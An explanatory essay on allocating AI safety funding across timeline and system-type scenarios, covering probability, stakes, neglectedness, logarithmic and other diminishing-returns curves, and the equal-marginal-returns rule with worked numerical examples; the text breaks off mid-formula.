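# Diminishing returns when funding concentrates on one AI scenario

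## Why the amount of existing work matters when choosing an AI scenario

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of it prepares for systems that do not exist yet, so the people who fund or do it have to guess what those systems will look like and when they will arrive. A *scenario* is one possible course of AI development. People in the field distinguish scenarios either by when transformative AI arrives or by what kind of system it is. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and *timelines* are forecasts of when it will arrive.

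A funder with $1 million to give may think that transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years and grow out of today's language models. To decide where the next grant should go, she needs to consider both how likely that scenario is and how much good another million would do if it came about. The second factor depends heavily on how much other people have already spent on the scenario, or will have spent by the time it matters.

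### Probability times leverage

A clear statement of the two halves is in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts with the probability of each scenario and then asks for the expected impact of a given strategy if that scenario occurs. It calls this expected impact *leverage*. The value of a grant aimed at one scenario is then

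value = probability of the scenario × leverage in that scenario.

Suppose the funder gives one scenario a 60% chance and another 20%, and believes that her million would do five times as much good in the less likely one. Scoring the good done in the likelier scenario as 1, she gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for a grant there and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for a grant aimed at the other. The less likely scenario has the better claim on the money whenever its advantage in leverage is larger than its disadvantage in probability, which here is a factor of three. (Many grants do some good in more than one scenario. For those she adds up probability times leverage across all of them. The share of work aimed at one scenario that is also useful in another is its *spillover*.)

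People with the same forecast can still have good reason to do different things. For example, Delaney suggests in *What timelines to act on* that staff at the leading AI developers should focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives very early, and high-school students on scenarios where it arrives later. A student can do little by next year but perhaps a great deal within fifteen years.

To see where existing work enters, it helps to take leverage apart. Four terms recur in these arguments:

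- *Probability* is how likely the scenario is to occur.
- *Stakes* are how much better the world would be if the scenario went well.
- *Tractability* is how much progress a given proportional increase in work would buy.
- *Neglectedness* is how little work a problem will have received by the time people need its solution.

The last three multiply together to give leverage:

good per extra dollar = (good per unit of progress) × (progress per 1% more work) × (% more work per extra dollar).

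Only the final factor depends directly on how much work there is. If a scenario will have received $10 million of work in total, another $1 million is a 10% increase. If it will have received $200 million, the same grant is a 0.5% increase. With equal stakes and equal tractability, leverage is twenty times higher in the less crowded scenario. If that scenario has the 20% odds above and the more crowded one has the 60% odds, a grant to the less crowded one is worth nearly seven times as much. These sums are invented, and tractability may change as work accumulates. It stays constant under logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total work adds the same amount of expected success.

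The amount of work that matters includes future work as well as existing work. If the answer to a problem isn't needed for twenty years, a problem with three researchers today may be crowded by then. This makes neglectedness harder to judge, because a funder has to forecast other people's spending as well as look up what they spend now. Even the current division of effort is poorly known. Delaney says it would be interesting to have an analysis of how much safety work currently goes to each timeline.

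The stakes in each scenario are also hard to estimate. Forethought made a rough estimate of how good the future would be if AI systems do not take control from humans. The estimate was 30 to 50% higher if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2035 than if that happens by the end of 2027. On those figures, cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth about as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The researchers put little weight on the numbers. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have given the earlier date the higher value. Their main point is that the calculation should include stakes.

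A worked example by tlevin on the blog Multiplier shows how much leverage can change an answer. tlevin uses the share of all important decisions about AI that will fall in each period, which combines probability with stakes, rather than the probability of a particular AI milestone. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed the starting figures in conversation. tlevin then triples the weight of the years before 2029, on the grounds that fewer people will have had time to help and that the companies and politicians involved are easier to identify. tlevin also cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third.

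| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting by leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The post compares starting work at once with spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make someone 40% more effective until 2036. By the unweighted shares, the degree is slightly better, with 63 (1.4 × 45) against 60 for starting at once. With the leverage weights, the degree is much worse, at roughly 60 against 87.

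This argument depends on the multipliers, which are weakly supported. They come from the median answers to a somewhat different question in an internal 2024 survey, and tlevin concedes that they may be "totally wrong". tlevin is also unsure whether the field's current allocation is far from the weighted one, and so does not call for a large shift of resources. A high weight on early arrival is a reason to move money to that scenario only if it does not already receive a matching share.

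### The next grant and the average grant

A funder's leverage depends on what her next grant would add. Funders usually estimate it from the results of past grants, which can be badly misleading because those results show the average return on money already spent.

Suppose a fellowship programme has made ten grants, each of which led to 10 useful research results, and its one remaining applicant would produce a single result. A newer programme gets 4 results from each grant and would get 4 from its next. A funder choosing between them now would get four times as many results for the same money from the newer programme. Funding the last applicant would still leave the older programme with an average of 101 ÷ 11, or about 9.2 results per grant, which is more than twice the newer programme's average. But that average mostly reflects the first ten grants, which somebody else has already paid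 for.

The *marginal return* is the expected benefit of one more unit of money or work, and it should guide the next grant. Earlier work can be worthwhile even when the marginal return is now low. In the example, the first ten grants were by far the best option available, and cancelling them to send all the money to the newer programme would be a mistake. The comparison applies only to the next grant, and funders have to repeat it after each one because the newer programme will also run short of good applicants.

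Funders can easily find a programme's track record, but not its marginal returns. The best proposal a programme is currently turning down is probably the most informative thing a funder can ask it for. If that proposal is nearly as good as the ones it accepted, the programme's average results are a fair guide to what more funding would achieve. If it is much worse, even a well-earned reputation is a poor reason to give the programme more money.

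### Dividing scenarios by date and by kind of system

The idea that the best safety work depends on the scenario, and that extra work within a scenario brings diminishing returns, is older than the current language models. An early project abstract on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, proposed a model of what extra resources for AI safety would achieve. According to the abstract, the most cost-effective work depends on when human-level AI arrives and which architecture produces it, two distinctions that are still used to separate scenarios.

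Dividing scenarios by date separates work that can help immediately from work that takes years to help. For a 2027 arrival, Forethought gives the example of writing detailed plans to reduce risk with techniques that are ready to use now. Outreach to school and college students looks much less valuable in that scenario, because few of them could be doing research in time. It looks better if the critical period comes in 2035 or 2045.

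Work can be divided by kind of system, according to whether it relies on the properties of language models. Language models learn a good deal about human values from human text, which Forethought thinks makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. Research on how to make that training reliable suits a scenario in which the dangerous systems are language models. A system that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games such as *StarCraft* would lack this knowledge, so researchers would first have to work out how to give it human goals.

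The two divisions overlap. Forethought thinks that if superintelligence comes soon, it is especially likely to come from the current paradigm, so a funder who prepares for early arrival is mostly preparing for language models, even if she doesn't intend to. But the divisions are still distinct, because language models might be the systems that reach superintelligence and still take until 2045 to do it.

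### How far the forecasts disagree

In 2026, forecasters are far from agreeing on dates. If they agreed on one scenario, differences in leverage would have to be enormous to matter.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, are at the early end. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) puts Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" at mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's at mid-2030. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

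*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates from a survey in April and May. The median expert gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 2047. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast the year in which most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. They gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%.

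The twenty-year gap between these medians overstates the disagreement because the two milestones differ. An automated coder replaces one occupation at AI companies, while the panel's AGI has to outdo strong professionals in every occupation at a limited cost. A person could consistently expect the coder in 2028 and AGI much later.

Some of the disagreement is still real, and it has grown since the spring. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved its dates slightly earlier and made explicit that they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The larger change came in November, after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead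 and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human researchers. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

That last milestone allows a fairer comparison with the panel because it requires at least as much skill as the panel's AGI, though it has no cost limit and does not require a panel to agree. The AI Futures forecasters give it a 35 to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

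There are reasons to distrust both ends. The panel answered before METR's report, and its members have tended to underestimate progress. Its median expert expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the past 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. These short-range misses are some evidence against a median of 2050, though they cannot test it directly.

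The November forecast relies heavily on a single report, which the forecasters name as the biggest influence on their change of view. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that a plan is bad if it has no fallback for a later date. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cites intermediate estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, under yet another definition.

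None of these forecasts is lopsided enough to decide the grant. A 65% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 means odds of less than two to one, so the funder should still aim at later arrival if she thinks a grant there would do twice as much good. If she accepts the panel's forecast instead, the odds against AGI by 2039 are about four to one, and early arrival is still the better target if a grant there would do more than four times as much good. The multipliers in the Multiplier example are rough, but they differ by a factor of nine between the earliest period and the latest.

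## Why extra work on one problem achieves less and less

Returns diminish when each extra unit of money or work adds less than the one before. In research this happens for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

### Why returns fall

Funders pay for the best projects first. If a grantmaker ranks fifty proposals and has money for ten, any increase in her budget goes to the eleventh. The drop in quality depends on how widely the proposals vary and how well she can rank them. A grantmaker who picked at random would see no decline, because her eleventh grant would on average be as good as her first.

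Organisations also hire the best applicants first, so a group that doubles in size within a year probably has to take people it would previously have turned away. In a growing field, though, later recruits may for a while be better than the early ones, because higher salaries and more prestige can attract stronger applicants.

Researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose 100 researchers each pick at random from 100 equally promising ideas. They will try about 63 of the ideas, because many will pick the same ones. With 200 researchers the number rises to about 87, so the second hundred add only about 23 new ideas. Coordination can prevent much of this duplication, and some repetition is useful for checking results.

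Finally, some steps have to happen in order, however many people join. A project might have two years of such steps, plus eight researcher-years of work that people can share. One person would finish in ten years, two people in six, four in four and eight in three. Sixteen people would need two and a half years, and no number of people could finish in less than two. This matters a lot when there is a deadline, because the only way to get past these steps sooner is to start them earlier.

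### Logarithmic returns from not knowing the difficulty

None of this determines how fast returns fall. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived a rate in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* by starting from the assumption that we don't know how hard a problem is.

The argument for diminishing returns assumes, for simplicity, that a problem has a fixed difficulty and stays entirely unsolved until people have put in that much work, at which point it is completely solved. People can estimate the difficulty of some tasks fairly well, such as giving every child a laptop. For others, such as writing down a concrete description of human values, they may not know the difficulty to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this level of uncertainty is that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance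 of containing the true difficulty.

Suppose a problem could take anything from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and the answer is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between them. There are four tenfold ranges, so each has a 25% chance. If x is the bottom of the range, y the top and z the total work so far, then

chance of success by z = log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x).

Each tenfold increase in work adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, so each doubling adds about 7.5 points (log 2 ÷ log 10,000), whatever the starting level. That gain takes another 1,000 researcher-years if 1,000 have already been done, but another 10,000 if 10,000 have been done.

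The marginal return is the slope of this curve, 1 ÷ (z × w), where w is the natural logarithm of y/x (here about 9.2).

| Total work (researcher-years) | Chance of success by then | Added by one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.011 points |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.0011 points |
| 100,000 | 75% | 0.00011 points |

One more researcher-year is therefore worth a tenth as much at 10,000 as at 1,000. The guess about the top of the range matters little. If the true upper limit were 100 million researcher-years instead of one million, every number in the last column would fall by only a third, and the tenfold ratio between rows would not change.

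Failed work also changes the estimate. If people have spent 1,000 researcher-years and the problem is still open, they can rule out the lowest range and spread its 25% over the other three. One more researcher-year then has about a 0.014% chance of solving the problem, instead of 0.011%. Because the problem might be impossible, Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying the result by the probability that a solution exists.

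For AI safety, z, the total work on the problem, has to include future work. Even after 1,000 researcher-years have failed to solve the problem, one more is five times as likely to make the difference if the final total will be 2,000 as it is if the total will be 10,000. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) used this reasoning to compare work on scenarios where AI arrives early with work on those where it arrives late.

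Logarithmic returns also limit how much tractability can vary, because tractability is then the chance that one more doubling of work solves the problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a 10% chance per doubling as its baseline. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, which is rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance of being solved. The essay concludes that most problems worth considering lie between these extremes. The amount of existing work can vary by far more than a factor of a hundred, so it will often matter more than tractability.

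### Fields with many problems

AI safety is a collection of problems, and funders care about progress on all of them. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues that returns to a whole field should be roughly logarithmic too. He assumes that the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable.

Suppose ten problems take about one researcher-year each, ten take about ten and ten take about a hundred. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions take 10 researcher-years in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. If each group is worth about the same, each tenfold increase in effort produces roughly equal progress.

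The result doesn't depend much on how well researchers choose their problems. With full information, they would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of work, and returns would again be roughly logarithmic over a central range. With no information, they might work on everything at once, but they would still solve the easiest problems first, and returns would fall a little more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, doubling the work from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He suspects that the difference is mostly an artefact, because the model runs out of problems while researchers in real fields tend to find new ones.

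The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the rest. If AI safety depends on a single breakthrough, it is better modeled as one problem of unknown difficulty. The marginal return is again inversely proportional to total work, but only in expectation. Most of the work would look wasted until the breakthrough came.

### When early money does less than later money

Assuming equal odds in every order of magnitude strangely implies that the chance of success is exactly zero until work reaches 100 researcher-years. A log-normal belief is smoother. It is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the difficulty by ten, and it implies that returns first rise and then fall.

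Suppose the median difficulty is 10,000 researcher-years and the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, so the true difficulty has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 1,000 and 100,000. The marginal return then rises until about 50 researcher-years, which a hundred researchers would complete in six months, with about a 1% chance of having solved the problem. After that the marginal return falls, slowly at first, then about sixfold between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years and sixteenfold between 10,000 and 100,000.

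Returns rise for much longer if someone is more confident about the difficulty. With the same median and half the standard deviation, they rise until about 2,700 researcher-years, when the chance of success is about 12%. (Returns peak at the median multiplied by e to the power −σ², where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms.) But even the wider belief is slightly too confident for Cotton-Barratt's test, because it gives a 38% chance that the difficulty lies in its middle tenfold range. Someone as ignorant as he has in mind can mostly disregard the period of rising returns.

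Sometimes people know that small amounts of work will achieve nothing. One commenter on the tractability essay gives the example of a COVID vaccine. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on developing or distributing one, but increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have helped, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have.

New research areas have similar fixed costs. Somebody has to train the first researchers, build the tools and set up an organisation that can receive a grant. Another commenter had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a possible area for donors and found no organisation working on it, so there was nowhere to send money. An area may also need a *critical mass* of people, enough to review each other's work and build on it.

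With costs like these, progress plotted against money forms an S-shaped curve. It is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Suppose nobody has worked on a scenario and the first $3 million goes on setting up. The next four millions then add 4, 3, 2 and 1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. In the favoured scenario, each extra million adds 1.2 points. (All the points here already take account of how likely each scenario is.)

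A funder with $1 million who looks only at her own grant should give it to the favoured scenario, because it would achieve nothing in the empty one. A funder with $6 million should choose the empty scenario, where she would get 9 points instead of 7.2. She should stop at $6 million, because a seventh million would add only 1 point. When a scenario has almost no work, funders should compare whole programmes, because the return on the first dollar can make the scenario look hopeless and a simple logarithmic curve can make it look far too good.

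A small funder can get round this problem in several ways. If her grant persuades others to follow, she can reasonably count part of what they achieve. She can also pool her money. A comment on *Concave and convex altruism* mentions donor lotteries, in which small donors pay into a fund and a random draw decides who directs all of it. The winner then has enough money to justify the fixed cost of researching where to give. The neglected scenario may also need less set-up if researchers and tools from the favoured one are useful there.

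Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* criticises the effective altruism movement more broadly for using diminishing returns and easy early gains as working assumptions. His concern is with changes to large institutions, and it is reasonable, since a campaign for a new law may achieve very little with 49 votes out of 100 and everything with 51. But thresholds alone do not overturn the logarithmic model. Every problem in Cotton-Barratt's derivation has a threshold, and returns diminish in expectation because nobody knows where it is. S-shaped returns should change a funder's decision only when she has a fair idea of where the steep part begins. Funders often know roughly how much it takes to set up an organisation, but they rarely know how difficult the research will be.

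### Evidence from research in general

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure falling research productivity. They divided the rate of progress in a field by its effective number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and wages. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014. Sustaining that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so by this measure research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

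"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity has declined in crop research, in medical research and across the US economy, where it has fallen by an estimated factor of 41 since the 1930s. The paper estimates that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep economic growth constant.

If returns are logarithmic, exponentially growing effort produces steady progress. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred logarithmic returns in 1978, after observing that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a constant rate while resources grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, adds that US approvals of new drugs have followed the same pattern, though he accepts that running out of easy targets may not be the whole reason.

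The main criticism is about what counts as a unit of progress. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) points out that the productivity of chip researchers fell 18-fold only if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold. The growth in transistor counts fits both assumptions equally well. Bloom and his co-authors replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their finding is about how hard it is to sustain exponential growth.

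This criticism is a serious problem for applying the 18-fold figure to AI safety. Funders there want to lower the chance of catastrophe, and nobody knows whether each good idea removes a fixed amount of risk or a fixed share of the remaining risk.

Guzey and colleagues also object to the 41-fold decline estimated for the whole economy. The estimate relies on total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. In the United States, this measure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Total factor productivity therefore seems a poor measure of innovation, and the estimate deserves little weight.

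Their challenge to the chip figure matters less to a funder. Bloom and his co-authors found an 8-fold increase in researchers, instead of an 18-fold one, when they left out research unrelated to semiconductors. The critics suppose that half of the remaining research was aimed at other uses of semiconductors, which would leave a factor of four. They then account for the rest by supposing that researchers became less able and companies more bureaucratic. They don't believe that productivity held steady, and want only to show how fragile the estimate is. But if researchers are less able and companies more bureaucratic, a funder's money still buys less, even if ideas are no harder to find.

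Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues dispute the decline itself in a newer study of patents at all US firms, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026). According to Coughter's summary, the data are business records from 1977 to 2021 linked to patents and research spending. Patents per unit of research input rose, and over time a given percentage increase in research came with the same or a larger percentage increase in patents. After accounting for growth in patents, the researchers found that firms' growth had fallen. The study is good evidence against a general shortage of patentable ideas, but weaker evidence about progress, because a firm can file more patents on smaller ideas.

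The two studies also differ in scope. Nicholas Bloom said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the open question is whether enough new areas appear to make up for it. Guzey and his co-authors reasonably conclude that case studies of single technologies cannot settle whether ideas in general are getting harder to find. But a funder choosing between scenarios needs to know only what happens when work piles up in one area while others stay empty, and single-technology cases are more relevant to that question. They suggest that returns decline substantially, though how much depends on the unit of measurement.

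### How steeply returns fall in a young field

AI safety is much younger than semiconductor or drug research, which is a reason to expect its returns to fall more slowly. Cotton-Barratt says that returns early in a field may be higher than the logarithmic rule predicts. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields but with its square root in new ones, which means returns diminished much more slowly in new fields. Cotton-Barratt notes that it is unclear how well a count of such people tracks progress.

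AI systems keep changing, so new models may create new easy problems as researchers solve the old ones. But if the field grows very fast, duplicated work and poor hires become more likely, and the field may have trouble hiring and making grants quickly enough.

Michael Dickens argues that work on existential risk shows no detectable diminishing returns, according to *Diminishing returns*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. His argument is about ten years old, and the field has grown much larger since. Even then, failing to detect a decline was weak evidence that there was none, because nobody can measure how much risk a given piece of work removes.

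Funders use different curves for different purposes. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, though the post suggests that this may be partly for convenience. For GiveWell, which recommends charities, Open Philanthropy has used a gentler curve, in which the marginal return is proportional to 1 divided by total spending to the power 0.375. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) also says that returns usually fall less steeply than people think.

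| Curve | Marginal return after spending doubles | After it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 77% of its earlier value | 42% |
| Square root | 71% | 32% |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 10% |

The choice of curve can decide where a grant should go. In the earlier comparison of a $200 million scenario at 60% odds with a $10 million one at 20%, logarithmic returns made the next grant nearly seven times as valuable in the $10 million scenario. If square-root returns apply to both, the grant is only about one and a half times as valuable there, and with the GiveWell curve the two are almost equal. A funder who thinks AI safety still behaves like a young field therefore has a much weaker reason to move money out of the more likely scenario, and a modest error in her probability estimates could eliminate that reason.

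## The rule of allocating until marginal returns are equal

Under the *equal-marginal-returns rule*, a funder choosing between two scenarios should give the next million dollars to the one where it would do more good. Because returns diminish, each grant to that scenario lowers the return on the next, until both scenarios offer the same marginal return. Moving money between them would then no longer help, and she should divide further grants to keep their marginal returns equal.

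The German economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen published the rule in 1854 as a law of consumer behaviour, now called Gossen's second law. Under this law, a shopper gets the most out of her income when the last dollar she spends on each good brings her the same satisfaction. If another dollar spent on coffee would bring her more satisfaction than her last dollar spent on bread, she should buy less bread and more coffee. A funder dividing money among AI scenarios faces the same problem.

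*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, deliberately applies the rule in global health. Staff convert health and income benefits into a single unit and move money to an area whenever another dollar would do more there than elsewhere. The paper doesn't cover the organisation's work on global catastrophic risks, where benefits are much harder to measure.

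### Deriving each scenario's share

Give each scenario a weight w, equal to its probability times its stakes times its tractability. Let x be the total work on the scenario and f(x) the curve that turns work into success. With a fixed budget M, the funder wants to maximise

w₁f(x₁) + w₂f(x₂) + …, subject to x₁ + x₂ + … = M.

Moving one dollar from scenario 1 to scenario 2 changes the total by w₂f′(x₂) − w₁f′(x₁), where f′ is the slope of the curve. If the difference is positive, she should make the move. If it is negative, she should move money the other way. She can stop only when the difference is zero, so at the best allocation

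w₁f′(x₁) = w₂f′(x₂) = … = λ

for every scenario that she funds. The common value λ is what one more dollar of budget would add. In a scenario that she rightly leaves unfunded, even the first dollar would add no more than λ.

In practice, λ is a minimum standard for grants. Open Philanthropy estimated the return on the least cost-effective dollar it expected to spend on global health, and called this its bar. According to Oehlsen, staff make a grant only if they expect it to beat the bar, and otherwise save the money for a better opportunity. If they consistently can't find enough grants above the bar, they lower it a little.

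Under logarithmic returns, which follow from not knowing how hard a problem is, the slope is 1/x. The condition becomes w/x = λ, so x is proportional to w and

share of the budget = the scenario's weight ÷ the sum of all the weights.

Two scenarios with equal stakes, equal tractability and odds of 70/30 should therefore get 70% and 30% of the money. Dividing money by probability alone is right only if stakes and tractability are equal. If one scenario is a tenth as likely as another but has ten times the stakes, and the two are equally tractable, they should get the same amount.

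Tractability can shift the shares in the same way, though probably within limits. In the logarithmic model, tractability depends on how many orders of magnitude the problem's difficulty might span. Cotton-Barratt notes that if one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and another's spans three, their tractability differs by only a factor of two. If the 30% scenario has the narrower range, its weight doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and the split moves from 70/30 to about 54/46.

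### A worked example

Suppose scenario A has a probability of 0.7 and will have received $95 million by the time people need its solutions. Scenario B has a probability of 0.3 and will have received $5 million. The figures are invented, and stakes and tractability are equal. Under logarithmic returns, the value of another million (in arbitrary units) is

- in A: 0.7 ÷ 95 = 0.0074
- in B: 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.0600

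The next dollar is therefore worth about eight times as much in B.

The best split of $100 million would be $70 million and $30 million, so A has $25 million too much. A funder usually can't take back what other people have spent, but she can direct new money. Suppose another $50 million arrives, bringing the total to $150 million. A should end up with 70% of that, or $105 million, and B with $45 million, so $10 million of the new money should go to A and $40 million to B. The marginal return is then 0.0067 in both.

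B has the higher marginal return until its funding reaches about $40.7 million (0.3 × 95 ÷ 0.7), so the donor should give her first $35.7 million to B and split anything beyond that 70/30 between A and B. A donor with $1 million doesn't need to split her own grant to help the field reach a 70/30 split, although this changes if several funders give at once.

| New money to A | New money to B | Gain, as a share of the best possible |
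|---|---|---|
| $10m | $40m | 100% |
| $0 | $50m | 99% |
| $25m | $25m | 96% |
| $35m | $15m | 87% |
| $47.5m | $2.5m | 56% |
| $50m | $0 | 41% |

Dividing the new money by probability, $35 million to $15 million, loses 13% of the possible gain because it ignores what each scenario already has. Copying the existing 95/5 split loses 44%. Giving everything to B loses only about 1%, so a funder who knows which scenario should get more of the new money loses little by using imprecise numbers.

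The funder also has to guess the final totals. Cotton-Barratt points out that she should average 1 divided by the total, not the total itself. Suppose B is equally likely to end up with $2 million or $8 million. The average is still $5 million, but the next million is worth 0.15 in one case and 0.0375 in the other. The average of those values is about 0.094, more than 50% higher than the 0.06 above. If she doesn't know how crowded a scenario will become, she should value work there more highly than its average total would suggest.

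### How the returns curve changes the shares

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt warns that the results of his own models depended heavily on this assumption, and that the conclusions could change substantially if returns fall at a different rate.

The split depends on how steeply returns fall. Suppose a scenario with weight w receives funding x, and its marginal return before weighting is proportional to 1 ÷ x^η, where a larger η means that returns fall more steeply. Weighted marginal returns are then equal across scenarios when x is proportional to w^(1/η). Logarithmic returns have η = 1, so odds of 70/30 give a 70/30 split. Square-root returns have η = 0.5, so each scenario's share is proportional to the square of its weight. With the same odds, the squares are 0.49 and 0.09, which gives a split of about 84/16.

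| Curve | Best split (A/B) | Value of the next dollar in B, relative to A | Best use of the new $50m (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 70/30 | 8.1 | $10m / $40m |
| Square root | 84/16 | 1.9 | $32m / $18m |
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell (η = 0.375) | 91/9 | 1.3 | $41m / $9m |
| Linear | 100/0 | 0.4 | $50m / $0 |

When marginal returns fall slowly, the more likely scenario keeps its initial advantage for longer, so it should receive more of the money. If returns are linear, it never loses that advantage, so the less likely scenario should get nothing.

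A funder can get a rough idea of her own curve by asking how much more she could spend if she lowered her bar for funding. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* shows that each of the first three curves corresponds to a particular mix of good and mediocre opportunities. If halving the bar would double the total amount people could spend on a scenario, returns are logarithmic. If it would quadruple that amount, returns follow a square root. On the GiveWell curve, the amount would rise more than sixfold.

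One commenter on the post still prefers the logarithmic model for how hard it is to find important breakthroughs. But he suspects that opportunities to fund research may follow a flatter curve, since there could be a lot of mediocre research to fund, especially once a funder advertises that she will pay for it. AI safety funders face uncertainty about both the difficulty of breakthroughs and the supply of research to fund, and it is unclear which curve is more accurate.

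The same formulas also give the probability at which a particular split is right. Under logarithmic returns, a 95/5 split between A and B is right for someone who gives B a 5% chance. Under square-root returns, it is right for someone who gives B about 19%, and on the GiveWell curve, about 25%. Someone who gives B a 22% chance would therefore consider B seriously underfunded under logarithmic returns, mildly underfunded under square-root returns, and slightly overfunded on the GiveWell curve.

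### Equal returns and unequal spending

The rule calls for equal returns on the last dollar, which does not require equal spending. In the worked example, those returns are equal at the best allocation of $105 million and $45 million.

Oehlsen gives an example with a much larger difference. A grantmaker who wants to save children's lives can fund malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa or childhood cancer treatment in the United States. In 2019, malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while tumours killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. A year of preventive malaria drugs costs between $5 and $6.50 per child.

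The grantmaker would start with the best malaria projects and work down the list. She would turn to cancer only when another dollar on malaria saved no more lives than a dollar on cancer. By then the malaria programme would probably be far larger. Oehlsen adds that no existing philanthropic organisation is big enough to reach that point, so a real grantmaker who followed the rule would spend the whole budget on malaria.

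Equal spending is right when the weights are equal. When they are unequal, it is nearly right only if marginal returns fall extremely steeply. Even if each doubling of work cut the marginal return to a quarter, the best split for odds of 70/30 would be 60/40.

A funder who follows this rule spreads her money across scenarios only because the return in each one falls as she adds to it. She is trying to get the best expected outcome, whereas an investor who diversifies often accepts a lower expected return in exchange for less risk.

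### When the whole field grows

Suppose that spending doubles in both scenarios, to $190 million in A and $10 million in B. Another million is now worth half as much in each (0.0037 and 0.03), but it is still worth eight times as much in B. Under logarithmic returns,

value in B ÷ value in A = (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (work on A ÷ work on B),

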